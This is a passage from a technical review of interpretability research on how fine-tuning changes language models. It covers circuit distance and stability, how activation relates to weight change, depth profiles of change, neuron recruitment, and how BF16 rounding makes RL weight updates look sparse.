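The change rate also counts changes that are later reversed. An edge just above the cutoff might drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, adding two changes even though the circuit ends up as it began. The edge counts are good evidence that connections were shifting during training, but they don't show how much the final circuit differed from the first.

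### Circuit distance

When a cutoff decides which edges belong to a circuit, a tiny change in an edge's score can change the circuit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this by adding up the changes in strength of every edge. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B using 15 datasets, ranging from arithmetic and sentiment to factual questions, and planned 20 observations in each of 10 epochs. Each component in their circuits was a single weight matrix, such as an attention head's query matrix or one of an MLP's matrices.

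They measured the causal effect $I_e$ of each edge $e$ by patching it and recording how far the logits $\mathbb{L}$ moved:

$$I_e=\left|\,\mathbb{L}_{\text{patched}}-\mathbb{L}_{\text{original}}\,\right|$$

Circuit distance adds up the changes in these effects between the base weights $\theta$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta'$:

$$CD=\sum_{e}\left|\,I_e(\theta')-I_e(\theta)\,\right|$$

A second measure, circuit stability, compares two circuits from the same checkpoint. The team drew two random subsets $s$ and $s'$, each with 20% of the task's data, found a circuit on each, and correlated the rankings of the edges:

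$$CS(\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho\left(\mathcal{C}_s^{\theta'},\mathcal{C}_{s'}^{\theta'}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the edges have the same order in both subsets. Chen and colleagues interpret high stability as a sign that the model has consolidated the skill.

During training on each target task, the model was usually also trained to preserve its outputs on another dataset, most often the science questions of OpenBookQA. The table gives circuit distances for Mistral-7B, in units of $10^{-5}$. The paper calls a task mastered if the base model scored above 70% and unmastered if it scored below 40%.

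| Task | Base model's level | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (choosing a pronoun) | Mastered | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Mastered | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Winogrande (resolving references) | Mastered | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Bool (logical expressions) | Unmastered | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Arithmetic | Unmastered | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| SA (grammatical agreement) | Unmastered | 1.89 | 0.98 |

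Circuits changed less on tasks that the model could already do. The average attention distance was 0.98 for mastered tasks and 1.64 for unmastered ones, and the average MLP distances were 0.74 and 0.92. These results fit the gradient argument that well-predicted data produce smaller updates, but six tasks are too few to separate the effect of mastery from other differences between the tasks.

The circuit changed even on Gender, where the base model's accuracy was above 85%. The paper calls this drastic migration, but Gender had the smallest attention distance in the table. The team also trained on 500 examples that the base model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. It fell by 2.7 points on Gender, 6.9 on SST-2 and 5.9 on Winogrande. The circuits changed on these examples too, but some of that change may reflect damage to the skill rather than its transfer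 to new components.

### Attention and MLPs

Attention distances exceeded MLP distances on nearly every task and were higher for tasks that depend mainly on attention. When the model learned to continue a repeated sequence or reverse a list, attention distances were 1.54 to 1.65 and MLP distances were 0.74 to 0.84. For two factual datasets, FEVER and zsRE, attention distances were 1.15 to 1.20 and MLP distances were 0.41 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues conclude that skills in attention heads migrate readily, while knowledge in MLPs mostly stays in place.

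Gender is an exception in the table above, and its result depended on what else the model was training on. When the other tasks were SST-2 and grammatical agreement instead of OpenBookQA, its attention distance was 1.44 rather than 0.89, and its MLP distance was 0.61 rather than 0.95. A circuit distance therefore describes the whole training setup, not just the task. Circuits also changed without other tasks. Training on sequence continuation alone gave an attention distance of 1.43, compared with 1.85 when ten other tasks were added.

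Attention and MLPs are hard to compare in these units. Mistral-7B has 32 attention heads for every MLP, so a plain sum over edges contains many more terms for attention. The paper doesn't explain whether or how its separate totals adjust for this. Each MLP matrix also contains the weights of thousands of neurons, which could exchange roles without changing the matrix's overall effect, and the distance wouldn't reflect this. The results support the claim that whole MLPs kept more stable effects, but not that the neurons inside them did.

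### Variation without any training

To interpret the distance between two circuits, we need to know how large it would be if the weights had not changed. A researcher could measure this by running the circuit search twice on the base model, with different examples each time. *Navigating by Old Maps* does not report this baseline. Its distances start at zero because it compares the initial circuit with itself.

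The stability scores suggest that the variation could be considerable. Before any training, edge rankings from two subsets of the data had a correlation of only 0.63 for sequence continuation and 0.78 for biology questions, so a different sample can noticeably change the ranking even in an unchanged model. We can't subtract these correlations from the circuit distances, because they measure agreement between rankings rather than the size of effects, and because each subset contained only a fifth of the data.

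The problem may be worse early in training. In a run on sequence continuation alone, stability fell from 0.63 to 0.16 after two epochs, then rose to 0.89 after ten. Circuit distance peaked at 1.65 after three epochs and ended at 1.35, so it grew fastest while the circuits were least reproducible. Accuracy fell from 45% to zero, stayed there until after the fourth epoch, and reached 88% at the end. The model apparently lost the skill and then relearned it, so the early distances don't show a working mechanism moving smoothly to new components.

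Chen and colleagues considered whether small samples could make circuits appear to migrate. On the indirect object task, they increased the fine-tuning dataset from 500 to 100,000 examples, and the attention distance fell only from 1.57 to 1.50. This is some evidence against small samples as the main cause. But more training data also changes the training itself, and a larger sample wouldn't remove variation from the search method.

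Other work confirms that circuit searches are unstable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG, the method used in the mathematics study, can find significantly different circuits when researchers resample data from the same source. Different sentence templates also produced distinct circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested GPT-2 small on the same two tasks that Chhabra and colleagues used. Importance scores varied between inputs even when causal effects were measured exactly rather than approximately. The paper leaves open the possibility that a circuit has a stable core and a changing periphery.

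Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring this variation. They changed between 10% and 90% of the problems in their data, searched for circuits again in the same model, and measured how many edges the circuits shared. Circuits were more consistent in both the base and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialized one, so they are unlikely to be pure noise. But it would be more useful to compare this variation with the changes during training.

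### Whether amplification and migration conflict

"Amplified" and "migrated" can describe the same change. Suppose three edges have effects of 5, 3 and 1. If fine-tuning changes them to 1, 3 and 5, the most and least important edges swap places, and the circuit distance is 8. If fine-tuning instead doubles every effect, to 10, 6 and 2, the order stays the same but the distance is 9. Amplification alone can therefore produce a larger distance than a swap.

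To compare tasks with different logits, *Navigating by Old Maps* divides its distances by the largest range of effects. Unless it does this separately for each checkpoint, the distance would still increase if all effects grew by the same factor. In GPT-2, the logit difference grew more than sevenfold over 100 epochs, so a circuit could have shown a very large distance even if its heads kept their roles.

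The model's starting ability probably also matters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 small almost always chose the right name in the indirect object task, while the models in the mathematics study got most problems wrong. Training could mostly strengthen existing behaviour on the names, but it had to produce new behaviour on the mathematics problems. The smaller distances on mastered tasks are consistent with this. Knowing the task isn't enough to predict the outcome, because models can start at different levels on the same task. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the indirect object task rose by 28 to 36 points during fine-tuning, so it had much more to learn than GPT-2 small did.

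Researchers can run the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model to distinguish migration from amplification. If the skill has moved, the old circuit should perform badly. Chhabra and colleagues ran this test in GPT-2, and the old circuit kept nearly all of the new circuit's performance after long training. Prakash and colleagues found a larger shortfall in entity tracking, though the old circuit still accounted for most of the performance. Neither the change rate nor the circuit distance shows whether the old circuit still works. The evidence best supports the view that fine-tuning largely keeps the existing circuit when the model already does the task well. The evidence for migration on harder tasks is suggestive but lacks a proper baseline.

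### From circuit change to weight change

None of these studies compared circuit changes with weight changes component by component. A change in an early layer can make a late head more or less important without changing the head's own weights, as suggested earlier for instruction tuning. The negative name movers in GPT-2 may be one example.

Edges in a transformer also have no weights of their own. A head writes to the residual stream with its output weights, and a later head reads from the stream with its query, key and value weights. If an edge changes while both of its nodes stay in the circuit, the cause may be a weight change in either node or in a layer before or between them, so nodes can stay in the circuit even if their weights change.

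Weights can also change without altering the circuit much. Many small changes may cancel out or affect only other tasks. Adam tends to move weights even in components that have no measurable effect on the task. When a component enters a circuit, this shows that it has become more important, not that its weights changed more than those of components that were there from the start.

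## Direct measurements of activation against weight change

A direct test of whether activation predicts weight change would rank a model's components by their activity on the fine-tuning data, rank them again by how far their weights move, and compare the two rankings. Jin and colleagues came closest by comparing the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B with the general instruction-tuned version.

### Channels ranked by activation and by weights

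For each kind of text, they ran 1,500 samples through both models and recorded the output of every channel. A channel's activation score is the average gap between the two models over the answer tokens:

$$\Delta a_i=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|a_{i,t}^{\text{math}}-a_{i,t}^{\text{general}}\right|$$

The weight score is the length of the difference between the two models' rows of weights, $\lVert w_i^{\text{math}}-w_i^{\text{general}}\rVert$. For mathematics and science in English and Arabic, the top 1% lists by activation and by weight score overlapped by 3.8% to 5.6%, compared with 1% expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but the activation list omits about 95% of the channels whose weights differed most.

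The overlap varied much more across other languages and models:

| Models compared | Text | Overlap of the top 1% lists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and general | Mathematics and science, 11 languages | 2.7% to 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics and general | Same | 4.0% to 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, coding and general | Same | 4.9% to 8.1% |
| WizardMath-13B and LLaMA-2-13B | English mathematics, science and code | 9.2% to 9.6% |
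| Tulu-2-DPO-13B and LLaMA-2-13B | Same | 18.8% to 19.9% |
| WizardLM-13B and LLaMA-2-13B | Same | 30.0% to 36.2% |

The LLaMA-2 rows are the most relevant because they compare a fine-tuned model with its own base model. Their overlap was 9 to 36 times chance, though at least 64% of the channels didn't match. The Qwen rows compare two models trained in different ways from a shared base, so a channel that both kinds of training changed identically would show no difference. The Qwen mathematics models also had continued pretraining on a large amount of mathematical text, which moves weights much further than ordinary fine-tuning.

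The high LLaMA-2 figures may be partly due to which layers the channels are in. Within each LLaMA-2 pair, the activation lists for mathematics, science and code shared 82% to 89% of their channels, so they mostly reflected a general shift between the models rather than a response to one subject. Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these channels are in shared parts such as the output layer. If the weight list also contained many channels from that layer, it would overlap with the activation lists even if activation and weight change were unrelated within the layer.

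The results by language don't clearly support the idea that training changes what its data activates. The weight ranking is the same for every text, so only the activation ranking can make the overlap vary between languages. In the 7B mathematics comparison, the overlap for mathematics was lowest in Chinese (2.7%) and English (4.7%), the two languages in which the mathematics model is strong, and highest in Hungarian (21.7%). We might expect the opposite if the model's training data had determined which weights moved. In the 1.5B models, however, Chinese and English had the third and fourth highest overlap of the 11 languages, so the 7B pattern may not mean much.

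### Why the two rankings are not independent

The activation score measures an effect of training, so it can't tell us how well activation before training would have predicted the weight changes. A channel's output is its row of weights times its input, $w\cdot x$. If training changes the row by $\Delta w$ and changes earlier layers so that the input shifts by $\Delta x$, the output changes by

$$\Delta w\cdot x+w\cdot\Delta x+\Delta w\cdot\Delta x$$

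The base model's output, $w\cdot x$, cancels out. The first term contains the weight change, so the two rankings would tend to overlap even if base activation were unrelated to which weights change. The second term can be large for a channel whose own weights never changed, which may explain many of the mismatches.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) studied a few activations that are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, these kept largely the same values and positions after instruction tuning, but in Mixtral the massive activations on the newline token disappeared. A strongly active component can thus have a small activation difference, so a ranking by activation difference might not put it at the top as a ranking by base activation would.

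### How row size affects the weight ranking

Jin and colleagues used an absolute norm for the weight score, which favours long rows. If each of the $n$ weights in a row moves by $d$, the norm of the change is $d\sqrt{n}$, so a row of 16,000 weights scores twice as high as a row of 4,000 for the same $d$. Rows in the MLP's last matrix are usually several times longer than rows in its first, because they have one weight per neuron rather than one per dimension of the residual stream. Adam tends to move weights by similar amounts, so row length alone could determine much of a ranking that pools all the matrices.

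A row with large starting weights can also rank highly by activation difference, because the term $w\cdot\Delta x$ grows with the size of $w$, even if fine-tuning doesn't change the row itself.

Other papers use measures that adjust for size. *Let's Focus on Neuron* (2024) uses the cosine similarity between a row of weights before and after training. This ignores the row's length, so it misses changes of scale. Doubling every weight, for example, leaves the cosine at 1. *Memorization* (2025) divides each weight's LoRA update by the original weight, because a small update can have a large effect on a tiny weight.

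Dividing each weight's change by its original value can make the changes look more concentrated than they are. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports a case in which the top 1% of parameters accounted for 70.59% of the total relative change. But if 7 billion weights followed a bell curve around zero and all moved by the same absolute amount, then by a rough calculation the top 1% would account for about 80% of the relative change, because some of the original weights would be almost zero.

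*Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) found that large gradients during fine-tuning tend to fall on small weights. In an image model, this relationship was stronger when fine-tuning from pretrained weights than when training from random ones. The result links gradients to a property of the base model, but that property is weight size rather than activation.

Comparing neurons within one matrix avoids the problem of row length, because every row has the same number of weights. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) did this for Llama 3 and a version of it fine-tuned to handle images, adding up the absolute changes in each neuron's weights. In its plotted example from layer 31, a small number of neurons changed far more than the rest. The paper did not measure how active those neurons had been on the training data before fine-tuning.

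### The missing correlation

No study appears to have published a correlation between how strongly a base model's components activate on the fine-tuning data and how much their weights later change. *H-Neurons* (2025) made a related comparison. It identified neurons whose activity in instruction-tuned models distinguishes hallucinated answers from true ones, then checked how much instruction tuning had changed them. In most of the models, these neurons were concentrated among those that had changed least. Classifiers trained on their activity in the tuned models also detected hallucinations in the base models, so the neurons probably became linked to hallucination during pretraining.

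That result is evidence against assuming that neurons with a clear function change most. But the paper selected neurons by how well they separate true answers from false ones, a criterion closer to the predictivity of skill neurons than to average activation. It also selected them in the tuned models. Instruction tuning may also have provided little training signal about hallucination.

A fairly simple experiment would measure the relationship directly. A researcher would record each neuron's average activation on the fine-tuning data, fine-tune the model once, and correlate activation with weight change inside each matrix. Comparing SGD and Adam runs would also test the theory's prediction that the correlation is much stronger under SGD.

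### Layers and depth

Researchers have measured change across layers more often than across neurons, though usually in the activations rather than the weights. The broadest study is by Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa passed the same 290 inputs through each model before and after training and compared the activations at seven depths. The main measure was

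$$\Delta_P=\min_R\lVert X-YR\rVert_F$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations before and after training, centred and scaled to the same overall size, and $R$ is the rotation that aligns them best. The result is 0 if the activations differ only by a rotation and about 1.41 if they are unrelated. Billa then fitted a line to the seven values. A positive slope means that activations changed more towards the output.

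The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs that used standard training methods and −0.03 in the other. The change was more concentrated in some architectures than in others. By a second measure of similarity, the final layer accounted for 98% to 100% of the total change across the seven depths in GPT-2 and OPT, but only 37% to 57% in BERT-type models.

A layer's activations also shift when earlier parts of the model change, so these results don't show that the weights of later layers changed most. For example, when Billa froze the bottom half of the layers in BERT-base, trained to fill in masked words, activations 40% of the way up still moved by 0.090, compared with 0.113 when all the layers could learn. The layers up to that point were frozen, so the shift presumably came from the input embeddings.

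### The equal-step control

Activations might change more near the output simply because the later layers receive larger weight updates. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step so that

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}=0.001$$

for every layer $\ell$, while keeping the update's direction. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the slope should disappear.

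The result depended on the model and the training task. In sequential models, each layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's attention heads, while in parallel models the MLP and attention heads receive the same input. The table gives slopes for text prediction and for SimCSE, which trains a model to produce similar vectors for two versions of the same sentence.

| Model | Layer design | Text prediction, standard | Text prediction, equal-step | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal-step |
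|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |

Across all tasks, the sequential models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases. The parallel models did so in 3 of 8, and one of those slopes was just 0.018. This difference between designs did not hold in larger models. For text prediction with equal steps, the slope was 0.099 in the sequential OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in the parallel Pythia-1.4B.

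Besides changing the balance between layers, the control increased the total change in activations when Pythia-160m trained on text prediction. The seven distances added up to 0.98 under standard training and 4.96 with equal steps, although Billa chose the 0.001 ratio to keep the totals comparable. The flat slope may therefore reflect a much larger disturbance of the whole model. Billa gives a similar explanation for SimCSE, where the control enlarges tiny, noisy updates in the early layers.

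A slope that remains after the control is also hard to interpret, because activation changes can accumulate from layer to layer even when every layer's weights change by the same relative amount. The study is good evidence that activations usually change most near the output. It doesn't compare a layer's base activation with its weight change, so it can't show whether the more active layers are the ones training changes.

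### Recruiting inactive neurons

A rival hypothesis is that fine-tuning increases the use of value vectors that the base model hardly uses on the new kind of data. A value vector contributes little while its neuron's activation is near zero, so training could add a skill by making the neuron fire more strongly. If this were the main process, activity would increase most in neurons with low base activation, and researchers who selected neurons for high activation before training would choose the wrong ones.

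*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar idea, that large models contain "dormant" circuits which small changes can activate. However, its evidence comes from counting changed weights rather than measuring activation. Adam makes recruitment more plausible because it takes steps about as large for weakly active neurons as for strongly active ones. Recruitment would be harder in ReLU models, where neurons that are inactive on all the training data receive no gradient.

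*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) provides the best evidence that different neurons become important after fine-tuning. It listed the 200 neurons most relevant to each of three tasks in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, the base and instruction-tuned lists for each task shared between 8.5% and 29% of their neurons. Random lists would share at most about one neuron, so many of the original neurons stayed important, but most neurons in each instruction-tuned list were new.

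A neuron that is new to the list may already have been active before fine-tuning. It might have ranked 201st or 50,000th in the base model, and only the second case would be good evidence for recruitment. Some neurons would probably also enter or leave the list if researchers repeated the search on an unchanged model with different examples. The same uncertainty applies to *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025), which found new instruction-specific neurons in LLaMA-2-7B after fine-tuning, mainly in the early and late layers, while some of the original ones remained.

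### Evidence against large-scale recruitment

Rankings of all the neurons change much less than the lists of top neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared neuron importance before and after SFT in two mixture-of-experts models. The median correlation was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. In later stages of post-training, which included preference optimization, the medians were above 0.997. If SFT had replaced most of the important neurons, the correlations for SFT should have been far lower. They could still be high if only a few neurons near the top changed places, so they don't contradict the small overlaps between lists of the top 200.

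Broad measures of activity also changed little. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports that the share of non-zero activations in T5 did not change drastically after fine-tuning on question answering. Zhang and colleagues found a small rise in T5's share of active neurons. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* compared activation patterns by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one pattern into the other. The distances were small in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models, and the paper concludes that the pretrained neurons are largely reusable.

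The distance between two activation patterns can be small even when they share no active neurons. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the base model activates five of them. If the tuned model activates five different ones, the other 90 are inactive in both models, so the patterns match on 90% of the neurons.

A similarity score for a whole activation vector can also hide changes in its parts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between activations before and after supervised fine-tuning stayed above 0.96. But the similarity fell as low as 0.557, especially in deeper layers, when it compared features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can still differ by more than a quarter of their length,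 which could be enough to switch many features on or off. Each feature is a pattern across many dimensions, so a newly active feature isn't the same as a newly active neuron.

RL may also spread activity more widely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that activity in the connections between components was stronger and more varied after RL on mathematics. This could be because weak connections became stronger, as recruitment would predict, or because strong ones began to vary more from problem to problem.

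In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that two versions of a base model can use different neurons for the same task. They trained LoRA modules for mathematics on Qwen2-7B and its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, then plotted activations from each. The attention activations looked similar, but the MLP activations differed noticeably. A module trained on Qwen2-7B scored 81.0% on the GSM8K mathematics test with that model, but only 40.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. Randomly masking MLP neurons and dropping whole MLP outputs during training on Qwen2-7B raised the module's score with Qwen2.5-7B to 84.6%.

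These results suggest that the modules had come to depend on particular MLP activity in the old model. But both plots are of fine-tuned models, so they don't show which neurons were inactive before fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues also take the similar attention activations as a sign that the attention weights had barely changed, but similar activations don't establish that.

### Changes in what neurons do

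Fine-tuning can also change what a neuron contributes without changing how often it fires. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) compared which output tokens each value vector promotes most in π0-FAST, a robot-control model, before and after fine-tuning on a set of robot tasks. Nearly all the significant differences involved tokens for robot actions, and the tuned value vectors promoted some actions much more than others. Training had changed what these neurons write to the residual stream, whether or not they were already active.

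Many neurons seem to keep their meaning during instruction tuning. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) assigned each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B the token that best matched one set of its input weights. The token was the same in the base and instruction-tuned models for 75.4% of neurons. Some of the other 24.6% may have a new role, but others may have two nearly tied tokens whose order a tiny weight change could reverse.

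## Which individual weights change, and why updates look sparse

Researchers can compare a model's weights one by one before and after fine-tuning and count how many differ, instead of combining thousands of small changes into one number per channel or layer. After RL fine-tuning, most weights appear unchanged. Most of this apparent sparsity comes from the number format in which developers run and store the models, which hides small changes, especially in large weights. The counts therefore depend more on the size of the weights than on the activity of the neurons, which limits their use for checking whether training changes the neurons that the data activates.

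### Counts of changed weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared 10 published models, covering 7 RL algorithms, with their versions from before RL. Their "RL" includes methods such as DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged, depending on the model, which they summarise as RL updating 5% to 30% of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL. SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

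RL changed a similar share of the weights in almost every matrix, so the changes were spread across the layers. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, which hardly changed. These weights rescale the vectors that enter each block.

The RL updates were also nearly full-rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent patterns it contains. By comparison, LoRA at rank 16 can add at most 16 of these patterns to a weight matrix. Katz and colleagues showed that each token can add one pattern to the gradient, so training on many thousands of tokens can easily reach full rank. Scattered changes to individual weights also produce a high rank, whatever causes them.

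The share of weights that count as unchanged depends on how small a difference is ignored. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. When they lowered this threshold to 0.00000001, the unchanged share fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, though it barely changed in some others.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a tolerance proportional to its size, which amounts to requiring identical BF16 values. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. RL updates still look much sparser than SFT updates, but in some models RL changed the BF16 values of more than half the weights.

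### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether separate runs change the same weights. For each pair of runs, they calculated the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in the other. The chance level, in brackets below, is the share of all weights that changed in the other run.

| What differed between the runs | Weights changed in run A | Weights changed in run B | Share of A's changes also in B | Share of B's changes also in A |
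|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7% | 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 36.7% | 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% | 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The overlap was 1.6 to 2.6 times chance, even when the seed, data and algorithm all differed. Zhu and colleagues also found more overlap than chance in five RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the query matrix of one block, the average Jaccard index between versions was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. If every version changed the same number of weights, about 73% of the weights changed in one version also changed in another, compared with 60% by chance.

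Training on different data could change many of the same weights because some base weights are more likely to change under any training, or because both datasets activate the same components, such as neurons that fire on nearly all text. A run on general preference data changed 60.6% of the weights that another run on the same data changed, but 67.1% of the weights that a run on mathematics data changed. This is evidence that activity specific to one dataset doesn't decide which weights change, because switching datasets should then have lowered the overlap. However, the mathematics run changed fewer weights, and these may mainly have been weights that change easily in any run.

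### How BF16 hides small changes

BF16 stores each number in 16 bits. One bit stores the sign, eight store the nearest power of two at or below the number's magnitude, and seven store the number's position between that power and the next. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, so values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2 but about 0.06 between 8 and 16.

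When a computer rounds a weight to BF16, the result changes only if the exact weight has passed the midpoint between two neighbouring values. For a weight whose size is between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the distance from a BF16 value to the next midpoint is

$$2^{e-8}$$

This is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky use 1/256 as a rule of thumb and combine it with the size of an Adam step, which is usually close to the learning rate.

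In their experiments, the learning rate was 0.000003, which is about the size of a typical step. A weight of 0.02 is between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, so it has to move by $2^{-14}$, or about 0.000061, before its BF16 value changes. That is about 20 typical steps.

By the same rule, a typical step at this learning rate can visibly change only weights smaller than about 0.00077. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights were larger than that, and the median weight was 0.010 to 0.018.

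They then trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO. About 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet a similar share kept the same BF16 value. This rules out missing gradients as the main cause of the sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues had described about 72% of the weights in one run as never updated, but a weight can look the same in BF16 checkpoints whether it received no updates or only updates too small to show.

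Rounding also explains why the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 mattered. Below about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that, so the tolerance can miss changes to small weights, the ones most likely to change, even when those changes survive rounding to BF16.

### Updates before and after rounding

In the usual setup, called mixed precision, the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, and the model runs on a BF16 copy. A step that is too small to change the BF16 copy still changes the master copy. After about 20 such steps in the same direction, the BF16 copy of the weight of 0.02 would change too. If a developer trains the BF16 weights directly, rounding discards each small step. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that such training therefore needs a higher learning rate.

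Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the two copies in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They also rounded the weights to two other formats, FP16, which has finer spacing than BF16 at typical weight sizes, and FP8, which has coarser spacing. During one GRPO run, they counted the share of weights that changed per update:

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| FP32 (master copy) | 99.46% |
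| FP16 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

The updates were the same in every row, so the number format alone accounts for the difference. Four other RL setups gave similar results for FP32 and BF16.

Even in BF16, about 95% of the model's matrices contained at least one changed weight after each update. The model is a mixture of experts, and 98% of its expert matrices changed in each of ten consecutive updates, while 0.5% never changed. The router therefore didn't confine training to a few experts, although these counts don't measure how much each expert changed.

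### The evidence from full 32-bit training

If rounding causes the sparsity, training and storing a model entirely in 32 bits should remove it. Miahi and Belilovsky treat this as an established result, as do Zhu and colleagues, and both papers cite *RL's Razor* (2025). In that paper, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal studied why RL makes models forget less than SFT does. They considered sparse updates as an explanation and rejected it, because the same training in 32 bits produced models with identical performance and no sparsity. They report this in a single paragraph that gives no figures and doesn't name the model.

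The measurements by Hu and colleagues support the claim that the updates are dense before rounding. They don't confirm that performance stays the same, because the model still ran in BF16 and the counts covered one update at a time. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates would be large enough to survive rounding, and most of the sparsity disappeared. The conclusion about sparsity is therefore well supported, although the direct test is thinly documented.

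Counting changed weights is no more informative in 32 bits, however. Nearly every weight differs from its base value, and a change of one part in a million counts the same as a change of 10%. To find out where training acts, researchers need to measure the size of the changes and their effect on the model's behaviour.

### Small steps over a whole run

Rounding explains why few weights visibly change in one step, but not why many look the same after thousands of steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the rate Zhu and colleagues used, 61 steps in the same direction would change the BF16 value of a weight of 0.02. Yet after more than 3,000 steps of RL, over a third of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model had kept their BF16 values.

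Zhu and colleagues conclude that precision can't be the whole explanation. The optimizer works in 32 bits, so small updates in a consistent direction would eventually become visible. The weights that look unchanged must therefore have moved very little overall, probably because many of their steps cancelled out. If a weight took 3,000 steps of 0.000001, each in a random direction, it would typically end up about 0.000055 from its starting value, just short of the 0.000061 required for a visible change in a weight of 0.02. This is only a rough guide because Adam's successive steps aren't independent, but noisy gradients could leave many weights apparently unchanged without any mechanism that protects them.

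*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity gradually falls as RL continues, meaning that more weights visibly change. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same in a run with the PRIME algorithm, although the share of unchanged weights levelled off at around 80%. About 8% of the weights had changed at some point and then returned to their starting values.

This also casts doubt on one of their more surprising results. They repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had visibly changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the originals, at 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. Their weights were also nearly the same as the originals', with 94.0% matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

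But the frozen weights match almost automatically, because they ended the first run at their starting values. If 77% were frozen in the PRIME run, as the count for the published PRIME model suggests, only about 59% of the trainable weights matched. Rounding also makes the similar scores less surprising, because a weight whose BF16 value never changes has the same effect on the model's outputs as a frozen weight, even if its master copy has changed.

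### Why RL looks sparser than SFT

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. In RL, the model usually learns from its own outputs, to which it already assigns high probability, while SFT often uses text from other sources. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with SFT on its own correct answers, 91.2% of its weights were unchanged. DPO on less familiar data left only 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged in two other models. The penalty that some RL methods use to keep a model close to its starting point made little difference. The unchanged share was 69.8% with it and 68.8% without it.

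Familiar text produces smaller gradients, but Adam cancels most of the effect of this on update size. Familiarity could still matter if it makes the gradients less consistent in direction. Some of the models came from other developers, so differences in learning rate or length of training may also have contributed.

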